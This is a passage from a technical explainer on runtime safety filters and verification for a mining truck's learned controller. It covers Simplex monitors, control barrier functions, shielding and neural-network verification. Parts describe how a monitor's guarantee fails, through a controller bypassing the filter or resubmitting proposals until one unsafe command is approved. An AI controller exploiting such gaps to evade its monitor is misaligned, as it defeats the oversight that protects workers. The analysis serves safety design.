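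Those figures do not transfer directly to two sensors on a truck, because Hauge and colleagues counted failures across whole groups of similar equipment, including devices that do not back each other up, and the results varied greatly between installations. They are still a reason for the mine not to assume 5 per cent without evidence. The choice of β also matters more than the method used to calculate the PFD. Brissaud and Oliveira compared four methods and got very similar results.

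Shared software is probably worse than shared hardware. In a worked example for digital safety systems in nuclear power plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) gives a β of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. Two copies of a program will normally produce the same error when they receive the same readings, whereas two valves from the same factory may rust at different speeds.

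#### The controller and its barrier

The two sensors do the same job, but the braking function has to act when the learned controller misses something. The mine operator therefore needs to know how often the braking function fails in those cases.

Suppose, as before, that the controller misses an obstacle once in ten years. This is already optimistic. According to Markussen and colleagues, the standards require companies to assume more frequent dangerous faults than that in any control function that has not been developed to a safety integrity level or similar. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the missed obstacles occur in fine dust, which hides the pickup from the distance sensor as well but is too thin to trigger the sensor's check for blockage. The expected number of collisions is then

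0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0044) ≈ 0.0054 per truck per year

This is about twelve times the original figure, although no part has broken. A β taken from maintenance records would not include these cases, and a yearly test in a clean workshop would not reveal them.

### Checking for shared failures

Engineers usually start with a dependency analysis, looking for events that could disable several components. Hauge and colleagues separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. A calibration mistake is a root cause, and having one person calibrate every sensor is a coupling factor. The mine could train that technician better, or have a different technician look after the braking function.

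Software can help calculate the effect of common causes. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool in which an engineer defines a common cause and the faults it may trigger, simultaneously or in sequence. For example, debris from a burst aircraft engine could damage several components at the same time. The tool then builds a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident, and calculates the probabilities. These calculations include only the common causes that the engineer thought to define.

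For sensors, the mine can measure dependence directly. It could drive the truck past a dummy pickup 1,000 times in dust, glare and rain, with a safe escape route, and record what each system detects. Suppose the learned controller misses the pickup 50 times and the distance sensor misses it 20 times. If the misses were unrelated, both would fail together about once. If both fail together 15 times, the distance sensor has missed the pickup in 30 per cent of the runs where the controller missed it, compared with 2 per cent of all runs, and the safety case should use the 30 per cent figure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which deals with automated driving, likewise calls for engineers either to verify that channels are independent or to include the dependence in their statistics.

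Another method is fault injection, in which engineers cause faults on purpose and see what still works. On a closed track, they could cut the power to the learned controller's computer, flood its network with messages or freeze its camera image. They should also make the controller command full throttle while the braking function is applying the brakes, since a safety function must be able to override the controller. The truck should stop within the required distance in every test. If a fault in the controller's network delays the brakes by half a second, the controller and the brakes are connected in a way that the drawings don't show.

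Cyberattacks have to be treated separately because β describes accidental failures, while an attacker can look for the part that both computers share, which on the truck would be the laptop that updates them. *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (Øien, Jaatun and Thieme, 2025) sorts security measures as PSA sorts safety measures. Checking a component for malware before use is part of normal operation, while software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier. The paper also finds that security standards often require a measure without stating how well it must perform, so a company has to set that requirement itself. The mine might require that the braking computer accept new software only while a technician holds a key switch on the truck. A tester can check this by trying to install a program without the key, from both the laptop and the controller's network.

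### When sharing may be worth it

Separation costs money, and every extra part can break down or cause the truck to stop unnecessarily. Markussen and colleagues note that using AI in a control function may force a company to automate a barrier that a person used to activate, which can require new types of sensors and more advanced logic. For cars, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation* states that a fully independent channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically "neither economically feasible nor desirable".

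The right degree of separation also varies between systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) compares two detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. ATLAS has a dedicated safety system that can bring equipment to a safe state independently of routine control, while CMS uses a different arrangement. Sakharov argues that the design should follow from the physical system, the ways it can fail and what needs protecting.

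An independent sensor can also simply be a poor one. Suppose the learned controller's laser scanner misses 0.5 per cent of pickups, while the separate sensor that the mine can afford misses 5 per cent. Connecting the braking function to the scanner looks ten times better. But if the scanner caused the controller's mistake, the braking function will make the same mistake. If *s* is the share of the controller's missed obstacles that come from the scanner, the shared arrangement fails on a fraction

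s + (1 − s) × 0.005

of demands. This is below 5 per cent only if *s* is less than about 4.5 per cent. To justify sharing, the mine would have to know why its learned controller misses obstacles, and it may not have enough experience to say.

The mine could instead connect both sensors and let either one apply the brakes. The scanner could then trigger a stop but not cancel one, so the separate sensor would protect the truck as well as before, provided that a fault in the scanner could not spread through the wiring. The truck would make more unnecessary stops.

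*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) goes further and lets a verified safety layer use some outputs of the machine-learning system it guards. The paper proves that the safety layer keeps its guarantee if those outputs come from a function independent of the one the layer protects against. Its example is lane detection, which must be correct for safe driving whether or not the safety layer uses it. By the same reasoning, the truck's braking function could use road-edge positions from the learned system to avoid braking for rocks beside the road. The proof assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain. The independence condition may also be hard to meet on a real truck. If one network detects both the road edges and the pickup from the same camera images, dust on the lens can make both detections wrong at once, and the guarantee no longer applies.

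## Can software that blocks unsafe commands be proved to work?

The guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain, so engineers must show that this holds for a real safety layer. If the layer is software that checks commands, they can partly show this with a mathematical proof. The proof can cover every command the learned controller might produce, including ones that never came up in a test. But it applies to a model of the machine, and in experiments on real vehicles and robots, much of the trouble has come from differences between the machine and the model.

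The simplest runtime safety filter rejects anything outside fixed limits, as a rig's control system does with the drilling targets it receives from Corva. Fixed limits are not enough for the mine truck, because driving at 12 m/s (43 km/h) is fine when a parked pickup is 100 m ahead but disastrous when it is 20 m ahead. The filter therefore has to predict what would happen if the truck followed a command.

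### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts: a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. One common version of the monitor, which *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes, works through the same steps many times a second:

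1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the machine after that command, then simulates the fallback controller taking over from there.
3. If the simulated fallback reaches safety, the command goes to the machine. If it doesn't, the monitor discards the command and the real fallback takes over.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can return control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable again. The monitor only has to check whether the system could still recover safely after a command, not whether the command is a good one.

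For the truck, the fallback is full braking, so the monitor needs the stopping distance. Suppose the brakes slow the truck by 3 m/s every second, and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. At speed v,

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 3)

At 12 m/s this is 6 + 24 = 30 m.

That 30 m figure assumes the learned controller's last command was to hold a steady speed, because the truck keeps following that command during the half-second delay. If the command was to accelerate at 1 m/s², the truck covers 6.1 m during the delay, reaches 12.5 m/s and needs another 26.0 m to stop, for a total of about 32.2 m. A truck that began this stop 30 m from the pickup would hit it at 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h. The engineer can remove the assumption by using the truck's maximum acceleration in the calculation, so that the proof holds whatever the controller does.

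Road conditions matter far more. If rain halves the braking to 1.5 m/s², the truck needs 6 + 48 = 54 m even at a steady speed. With a 30 m limit, it would hit the pickup at 8.5 m/s, about 30 km/h.

Suppose the road is dry, the controller sends ten commands a second, and the truck is doing 12 m/s with the pickup 35.2 m ahead. The controller has failed to detect the pickup and proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The monitor predicts that in a tenth of a second the truck will be 34.0 m from the pickup at 12.1 m/s. Stopping from there would take 32.6 m, so the monitor allows the command. A tenth of a second later, the controller proposes the same acceleration. The monitor now predicts a distance of 32.8 m at 12.2 m/s, from which stopping would take 33.1 m, so it rejects the command and brakes. The truck stops about 1.4 m short of the pickup.

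The monitor had already checked this stop one cycle earlier, before allowing the previous command. The proof relies on that earlier check. If the truck starts in a state from which the fallback works, and every command the monitor allows leaves it in another such state, then the fallback will work whenever the monitor uses it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the requirement for a car's emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that if braking begins anywhere in the safe set S, the car stays in S. The argument does not depend on how a neural network works.

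### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either passes a command or replaces it altogether. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula, usually written *h*, that gives the remaining margin of safety in any state. For the truck at distance D from the pickup, an engineer could use

h = D − (0.5v + v²/6)

The safe set is every state in which h is zero or more. At 12 m/s, h is D − 30, so a truck 50 m from the pickup has a margin of 20 m.

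Each command must then satisfy an inequality about how fast the margin changes:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The engineer chooses the value of α. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at up to 10 m/s, and a margin of 2 m at up to 1 m/s. The closer the truck gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses the edge.

The distance D shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes with the commanded acceleration a. Substituting both into the inequality gives

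a ≤ (αh − v)/(0.5 + v/3)

The table shows what this allows at 12 m/s with α = 0.5, and what happens when the learned controller proposes accelerating at 1 m/s².

| Distance to pickup | Greatest acceleration allowed | Effect on the proposed command |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 2.89 m/s² | Passes unchanged |
| 60 m | 0.67 m/s² | Weaker acceleration |
| 50 m | −0.44 m/s² | Gentle braking |
| 40 m | −1.56 m/s² | Firm braking |
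| 30 m | −2.67 m/s² | Almost full braking |

In each case the filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one. With a single command, it takes the smaller of two numbers. If the filter can adjust both steering and braking, it solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that minimises the squared difference between the proposed and actual commands. Liu, Hou and colleagues fitted a humanoid robot with such a filter, which took about half a millisecond to find each solution (*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, 2026).

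The guarantee holds only if the truck can brake as hard as the inequality requires. At 30 m the filter commands braking at 2.67 m/s², which the brakes can deliver on a dry road but not on a wet one. The inequality is also written as if commands took effect at once. The 0.5v in the formula leaves some room for the delay, but the engineer would have to prove separately that it is enough.

For the truck, a suitable h follows from school physics. For an aircraft, which has to respect several limits at once with limited control forces, finding one is much harder. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a method that borrows from Simplex. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state and takes the smallest margin along the simulated path as h. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

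actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set.

### Reachability analysis and shielding

Both methods so far start from a particular way of getting to safety. If the truck could also steer around the pickup, a filter that considers only braking would give up some perfectly safe states. Reachability analysis finds the largest possible safe set by working backwards from the accident. The engineer marks every state in which the truck is touching the pickup, then every state from which all available commands lead to a marked one if the disturbances are as bad as the model allows, and repeats this until no new states appear. Whatever remains unmarked is safe. In symbols, the value of a state z is

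V(z) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest margin ever reached

and the truck must stay where V is above zero.

The work grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for distance and 100 for speed, the truck has 10,000 states. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) use eight variables to model a car near the limit of its grip. With 100 values for each, that model would have 10¹⁶ states. They trained a neural network to approximate V instead, and they describe the result as uncertified because the approximation may be wrong somewhere.

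Shielding applies the same idea to a world with a finite list of states and actions. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that shielding is the form the arrangement takes in reinforcement learning. The mine could divide its haul roads into blocks, as a railway does, and let a truck enter a block only if the block is empty and the truck will still have somewhere to go afterwards. A computer works through every combination of truck positions in advance and lists the permitted actions, so the software can later block a bad one with a quick lookup. The proof is exact for the blocks, but it doesn't cover a truck that slides from one block into the next. Ten trucks on 50 blocks have about 10¹⁷ combinations, so the engineers would have to treat a few trucks at a time.

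| Method | What the proof assumes | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with simulation | The fallback behaves as simulated | A simulation for every command |
| Control barrier function | Some available command always satisfies the inequality | Finding h beforehand; a small optimisation for every command |
| Reachability analysis | The model includes the worst disturbance | Grows exponentially with the number of variables; quick to consult afterwards |
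| Shielding | The finite list of states describes the real system | Grows with the number of combinations; quick to consult afterwards |

Long simulations can be too slow for a fast machine. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a walking robot's filter, which looks five footsteps ahead and replans three times a second on one graphics processor. At 12 m/s, the mine truck would travel 4 m between such checks.

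### Filters on an aircraft, a car and a robot

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has also flown under machine-learning control. In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the filter's limits: an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a line on the map that the jet was not to cross, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g for the load on the aircraft and pilot. The final tests combined several limits, and in one of them the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

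The jet never crossed the altitude limits or the line, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. The filter had kept the *commanded* load within the limits, assuming the actual load would follow it smoothly, but the real jet overshot. Singletary and colleagues say that a safety margin or a more detailed model of the controls would solve this. They had modelled the aircraft as a point, with no wind, so it is reassuring that the jet stayed within the other limits.

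Sahin and colleagues tested their filter on a full-size electric car on a closed track. They told a professional driver to leave a marked corridor, which the filter was meant to prevent. While the car was moving, the filter changed 84.1 per cent of the driver's commands, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way from the driver. The car reached an acceleration of about 1 g and a top speed of 20.8 m/s, and it stayed in the corridor in every session. The requirement covered only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation. An autonomous racing controller then drove ten laps in each configuration, also without leaving the corridor.

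In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, an operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arm to operate one of two neighbouring, unpowered electrical switches. In each of 12 rounds the operator also tried to push the tool towards the wrong switch. The tool never touched that switch, and the operator completed the intended task in 10 rounds. The filter changed 8.45 per cent of commands when the robot stood in one place and 26.78 per cent when it stood closer to the wall. In 20 samples the tool was closer than the 50 mm limit, by less than 1 mm each time, because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands.

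A hostile pilot or driver is a good test, since a filter that works against someone trying to defeat it should also work against a controller that is merely mistaken. But a person can't send the odd, rapidly alternating commands that a neural network might, and none of these three tests had a learned controller giving the commands. An earlier Collins Aerospace demonstration of aircraft collision avoidance was more direct. One scenario, shown in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), used an intentionally defective neural network.

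Researchers have tested safety filters many times with learned controllers in simulation. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy without the filter hit the road boundary between 7 and 28.6 times on average, depending on the scenario. With the filter, it never hit the boundary in any of the four scenarios.

There have also been few real tests. A filter that failed on one attempt in ten would still have a 23 per cent chance of getting through 14 attempts without a failure. The flights are therefore much better evidence that the engineers understood the aircraft than they are of the filter's failure rate.

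### What must be verified besides the theorem

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out how a filter could help a neural network controller meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their argument about the filter replaces some of the direct verification of the network, but only for hazards that the filter's limits prevent. For the mine truck, those hazards still don't include tipping over. To show that the control barrier functions are correct, they ask for an agreed statement of each limit, a reviewed model of the vehicle, bounds on outside disturbances, known delays, a checked derivation, simulations of how closely the vehicle follows commands, and an analysis of unusual cases.

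For the truck, the mine would have to verify the physical model, the sensor errors, the timing, the code and the fallback, and that commands can't reach the brakes and engine by any other route.

#### The physical model

A safety proof can depend heavily on the accuracy of the model. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports a road test of a heavy truck that had to keep a safe distance behind a vehicle braking hard. The researchers fed the truck a recording of the leading vehicle to make the test repeatable. The controller had a safety proof and worked in simulation, but the real truck consistently violated the safety condition because its acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by up to about 4 m/s².

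The researchers then added a term to allow for this difference and tried nine settings, with three runs each. Five settings kept the truck within its safety condition throughout. The improved theorem guaranteed only a weaker limit, and for some settings that guarantee was almost useless. One setting that worked well on the road had a guaranteed margin of −202 m, so the evidence for its safety came almost entirely from the road runs.

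Sahin and colleagues used simulation to test what happens when the filter assumes the wrong grip. When it used the correct value, all 30 trials stayed in the corridor at every level of grip they tried. But 73 per cent of trials failed when the filter assumed a grip of 0.92 and the true value was 0.72. This is the same mistake as using the truck's 30 m limit on a wet road. Sahin's team drove the real car only on dry tarmac, with assumed values close to the true one, so nobody has yet shown how a large error affects that car.

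The model also has to include other people's behaviour. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) describes a test in which a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. A reachability filter modelled the drone as flying straight and failed to prevent a collision when the drone turned into the robot's path. A mine's model has the same gap if it treats pickups as parked, because a driver can pull out.

#### Sensor errors

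Suppose the truck's distance sensor can be wrong by 1 m and its speed reading by 5 per cent. A truck that appears to be doing 12 m/s may be doing 12.6, and would then need 32.8 m to stop on a dry road. Adding 1 m for the distance sensor raises the limit from 30 m to 33.8 m. An engineer who has reliable bounds on the errors can allow for them with simple arithmetic.

The harder problem is a danger that the sensors can't distinguish from safety. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that no filter can escape:

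ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the chance of approving unsafe commands, β is the chance of approving nothing when there is a safe command to approve, and δ measures how well the sensors separate two situations that need different decisions, with 0 meaning that their readings are identical. A truck doing 12 m/s, 40 m from the pickup, may continue for the moment on a dry road, but on a wet road it is already too late to stop. If dry and wet roads give identical sensor readings, a filter that lets the wet truck continue only 1 per cent of the time must stop the dry truck at least 99 per cent of the time. Better software can't change this, so the mine has to measure the grip or assume that every road is wet.

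#### Timing and code

At 12 m/s, the truck travels another 1.2 m for each extra tenth of a second before the brakes take hold. Safety depends on the longest delay, but experimenters often report averages. Liu and colleagues planned to check a command every 20 milliseconds. Their checks took only about 9 milliseconds on average, but 461 missed the deadline and one took 36.8 milliseconds. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, also reports an average, about 2 milliseconds, but states that the figure applies only to the computer used in the test. The mine would have to time its filter on the truck's own computer, under the heaviest load.

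The theorem covers the equations but not the program that runs on the truck. If a programmer mixes up kilometres per hour and metres per second, the truck can fail to stop in time even though the theorem is still true. The stopping-distance check is only a few lines long, so an engineer can review every line, test it on thousands of combinations of distance and speed, and perhaps prove that it matches the formula. This makes the filter easier to check than the neural network, but the advantage shrinks as the filter becomes more sophisticated.

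#### The fallback

A filter is only as safe as the controller it falls back on. The cruise-control study found that emergency braking could itself violate the safety constraint the filter was meant to enforce. The mine's braking trials already cover a full load on the steepest ramp, but the mine would have to test with worn brakes too and show that the truck doesn't skid sideways. It would also have to consider where the truck stops, because stopping just beyond a blind bend is a poor fallback when another truck is 50 m behind.

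#### No other route, and no second chances

The proof holds only if the learned controller cannot reach the engine or brakes without going through the filter. Wan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it "no bypass". The mine can check it by tracing each signal path, as it did for the braking function, and by trying to send commands around the filter. The controller must also be unable to change the filter's settings.

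Wan and colleagues found a less obvious way for a guarantee to fail, in which a controller keeps proposing commands until the filter approves one. Suppose the filter tests each proposal statistically and wrongly approves 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent after 10 attempts and 92 per cent after 50. This can happen without any intent to defeat the filter, because many planning programs work by trying one option after another.

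The remedy is to work out the whole set of permitted commands before looking at any proposal, and to limit the chance that this set contains *any* unsafe command. How often the controller tries then makes no difference. The truck's inequality already works this way, because it rules out every acceleration above a certain value, though it still depends on a correct model and good sensor readings. Under these conditions, Wan and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of an accident that is the same for every possible controller, even a hostile one. This gives reason to hope that a controller can be replaced without repeating the whole safety argument.

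### Filters that are too cautious, or that block each other

A filter that never lets the truck move is safe but useless. Engineers tend to add a margin for every uncertainty, and the margins add up. Suppose the truck's distance sensor has a range of 40 m. On a dry road, the truck can drive at 14.1 m/s and still stop within that distance. If the mine always sets the limit for a wet road, it falls to 10.2 m/s, more than a quarter lower. A mine manager who sees trucks driving this slowly on dry roads has a reason to ask for the filter to be turned off.

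This drawback also appears in experiments. In the 2022 road test, the most cautious setting added 25 m to a planned following distance of 25 m. Singletary and colleagues noticed that their filter began to intervene rather far above the altitude floor. They could have tuned it differently, but they chose to leave the pilot some control near the limits, so the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against those limits.

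In Sahin and colleagues' simulations, assuming too little grip also made the car leave the corridor. When the true grip was 0.92 and the filter assumed 0.72, 40 per cent of trials failed, almost as many as when it assumed 0.20 too much. The filter intervened so heavily that its own commands could take the car out of the corridor. So a mine can't rely on the most pessimistic grip value alone to handle wet roads. It would also have to test the filter with that wet-road setting on a dry road.

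Several groups have shown that much of these filters' caution is unnecessary. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a filter with a strict acceptance test accepted a learned controller's proposals only 35.7 per cent of the time on a simulated vehicle and 4.4 per cent on a robot arm. A test with an adjustable tolerance raised these rates to 98.3 and 97.1 per cent. The learned controllers broke the limits in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes without a filter, but never under normal conditions with the adjusted one.

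*Winning a Won Game* (2026) provides the clearest comparison, with 1,000 simulated races for each of three filters. A filter designed only to avoid collisions kept the car safe in 98.2 per cent of races, but the car mostly stayed behind its slower opponent and overtook once per race on average. With a filter that also accounted for the goal of getting ahead and staying there, the car was safe in 98.0 per cent of races and overtook 9.6 times per race. With a third filter, which accounted for getting ahead but not for staying there, the car was safe in only 56.8 per cent of races, so reducing caution in the wrong way can make a car much less safe.

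Another approach is to vary how cautious the filter is. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a learned racing controller without a filter crashed in 45 of 60 simulated laps, even in conditions it was designed for. Outside those conditions, it crashed in 10 laps with a permissive filter and in none with a cautious one. A filter that became cautious only when the controller's confidence dropped also completed all 60 laps, half a second faster than the cautious one. But this filter depends on the controller's confidence, and a controller that has missed a pickup may be entirely confident that the road is empty. The mine could make the filter more cautious when confidence is low, but never let high confidence reduce caution below a minimum set independently of it.

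The controller can also adapt to the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with the same filter they will have in operation, so they learn to avoid triggering unnecessary interventions. For the truck, this would mean fewer sudden stops.

Filters can also conflict. Suppose the truck must brake at 2 m/s² or more to avoid the pickup, but another truck is so close behind that braking harder than 1 m/s² would cause a rear-end collision. No command satisfies both limits. If two separate filters handle them one after the other, the second may undo the first one's correction. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all its limits together.

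On the F-16, Singletary and colleagues avoided the problem by merging the altitude and boundary limits into a single margin, equal to the smallest of the individual margins. Their backup manoeuvre, a level turn, suits both limits because it takes the jet away from the boundary without changing its altitude. They handled the g-limits separately by capping the command.

Filters can also work in layers. *Layered Safety* (2026) compares three designs on a four-legged robot. A filter that planned ahead failed all ten trials with moving obstacles when used alone. A fast filter that did not plan ahead was more robust but chose poor routes, and it sometimes failed because its model did not include the robot's motor limits. Using both filters together gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

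Even a well-designed filter can fail to find an acceptable command. This happened to Liu and colleagues when the robot's tool moved past the edge of an obstacle in the filter's model and the software could no longer calculate a valid limit. The arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds, until the operator asked for it to return, because nobody had programmed a time limit or an automatic recovery. Freezing was harmless for a laboratory arm, but a truck moving at 12 m/s can't stop instantly, so the mine has to decide in advance which limit to relax. For example, the truck could always brake for the pickup, with the truck behind receiving a signal to brake at the same moment.

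## What evidence is possible when part of the barrier is itself learned?

The mine truck's filter uses only the distance to an obstacle and the truck's speed. That is enough for a pickup parked in the road, but less useful for a surveyor crouching at the roadside, because a distance sensor gives much the same reading for a boulder. A truck that stopped for every roadside boulder would hardly move, so the braking function needs to recognise people, which in practice means training a network on pictures of them.

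Learning might also help keep the truck from tipping over in a bend, a danger that none of its barriers covers yet. Whether the truck tips depends on its speed, the tightness of the bend, the slope across the road and how the load sits. An engineer who can't find a formula for the margin of safety could simulate thousands of bends and train a network to estimate the margin.

The mine may be able to get a proof about the tipping network, because engineers can define "tipped over" using angles and speeds, and a computer can then check the network against that definition. It can't expect a proof about the person detector, because nobody has managed to define "person" using the brightness of pixels.

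### How to prove something about a network

Formal verification shows whether a network's output meets a requirement for *every* input in some region, where a test can only try some of them. Take a toy network that decides how hard the truck should brake while it creeps along at 5 m/s. The input x is the distance to an obstacle in metres. The network has two neurons, each of which does one subtraction and outputs zero if the result is negative:

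n₁ = max(0, 20 − x)

n₂ = max(0, 10 − x)

braking = 2.2 + 0.08n₁ − 0.08n₂

The mine requires braking of at least 2 m/s² whenever an obstacle is within 20 m. (With the usual half-second delay, that stops the truck in under 9 m.) A verification tool goes through these steps:

1. **Input region.** The distance x lies anywhere between 0 and 20.
2. **Bounds.** The tool carries this range through the network. The first neuron lies between 0 and 20, the second between 0 and 10. The weakest braking these ranges allow is 2.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 1.4, which is below 2, so the tool has proved nothing yet. It hasn't found a fault either, because n₁ = 0 needs an obstacle 20 m away and n₂ = 10 needs one touching the truck.
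3. **Splitting.** The tool cuts the region at 10 m, where the second neuron switches on. From 10 to 20 m, n₂ is zero and the braking is at least 2.2. From 0 to 10 m, n₁ is at least 10 and n₂ at most 10, so the braking is at least 2.2 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.2.
4. **Proof or counterexample.** Both halves are above 2, which completes the proof. If the mine had asked for 2.5, the tool could have tried x = 20, found braking of 2.2 and reported that distance as a counterexample.

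Better tools lose less precision in the second step because they track formulas in x instead of pairs of numbers. Below 10 m, both neurons are on, the x terms cancel, and the braking is exactly 3.0 m/s². The toy network also brakes at 2.2 m/s² on an empty road, which the requirement does not forbid.

Verification gets harder as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron may be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a tool rule out most of these without checking each one, but there is no guarantee that this will work for a given network.

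### How large a network can the tools handle?

The best recent evidence comes from a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool, which its makers had built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

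Verification has also become faster. One old set of problems concerns networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now has a time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The 94 per cent slightly overstates what the tools can do, because nearly half the problems were easy: a deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 1,551 of them. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the problems on the 138-million-number network let only a single pixel change. Tests on six image classifiers, trained with the aim of making them provably robust, show the limits of verification better. The pictures were at most 64 pixels wide, and each pixel could change by at most 3 per cent of its range. α,β-CROWN still left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unfinished after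 1,000 seconds each, including 14 per cent of the checks on one network.

The tools also have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round. A mine could guard against these errors by running two unrelated tools and requiring slightly more braking than it needs. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to produce a proof that can be checked separately.

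### Learned barrier functions

If the margin h in a control barrier function comes from a trained network, as it would for tipping over, the mine has to prove two things about it. First, the truck must not already be tipping in any state where h is zero or above. Second, from every such state, the truck's next state must also have h at zero or above. This second condition has the same form as the emergency-braking condition EB(S) ⊆ S.

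The proof does not depend on how the engineer found h. Poor training data will produce a network that fails the check, and the engineer can then add the counterexample to the data and train again. A learned barrier function is like a guessed solution to an equation, since a solution may be hard to find but is easier to check. So the barrier function seems to me the least worrying part of a barrier to learn.

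However, the check has to cover the whole range of speeds, bends and loads, not just a small region around some examples, which keeps the networks small. The competition's problems of this kind involve two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 adjustable numbers, with the machine's equations of motion and its controller built in. In another problem, about a small drone, the researchers replaced the equations of motion with a network trained to imitate them. A proof then applies only to the imitation, and someone still has to show how closely the real drone follows it. The road test of the heavy truck showed that this kind of gap can be large.

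Gusts, bumps and loose gravel make the truck's motion partly random. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one moment to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.02, the truck has at least a 98 per cent chance of staying safe, because more than a 2 per cent chance of B reaching 1 would push its average above 0.02.

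A condition that must hold "on average" is hard to check because an engineer needs to know how often each gust and bump occurs, and usually has only a finite set of recordings or a simulator. Cao and colleagues add that retraining on counterexamples cannot guarantee that the condition holds everywhere in a stochastic system. They therefore monitor the function while the system is in service instead of trying to verify it completely beforehand.

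### Why "detects every person" has no formula

To verify the person detector in the same way, the mine would need a region containing every picture with a person in it and no other pictures. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If a person steps left, thousands of those numbers change a lot, although the right answer stays the same. A smear of mud on the lens can hide a distant person by changing a few dozen. Pictures of people therefore don't form a simple region around any example. A formula that sorted all pictures correctly would itself be a perfect detector, so the mine wouldn't need the network.

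Engineers can specify a small region around one picture. They might require that no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel makes the detector miss the person in it. This property, called local robustness, is useful against sensor noise, but it doesn't cover the same person in a new posture or a different coat. The regions can be very small. One set of competition problems concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a haul truck shakes.

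Another approach is to generate the images with a neural network. In one competition problem, a network generates the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verification tool treats the pair as one network with five inputs instead of thousands. A proof covers every image that the first network can generate from the chosen range of inputs, but no verification tool can establish whether real pickups in real dust look like those images.

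### Evidence for a person detector

Without a complete specification, the mine has to build its case from several kinds of partial evidence. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for evidence about all the defined operating scenarios, from tests or analysis of the network. The test data must cover those scenarios and be separate from the data used in learning.

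Before anyone takes a picture, the mine writes down what the data for the truck must contain: people standing, crouching and half hidden behind a wheel, in clean and filthy jackets, at each distance that matters for braking, and in every kind of light and dust in which the trucks may run. Someone then has to check that the images meet these requirements and that the labels are right.

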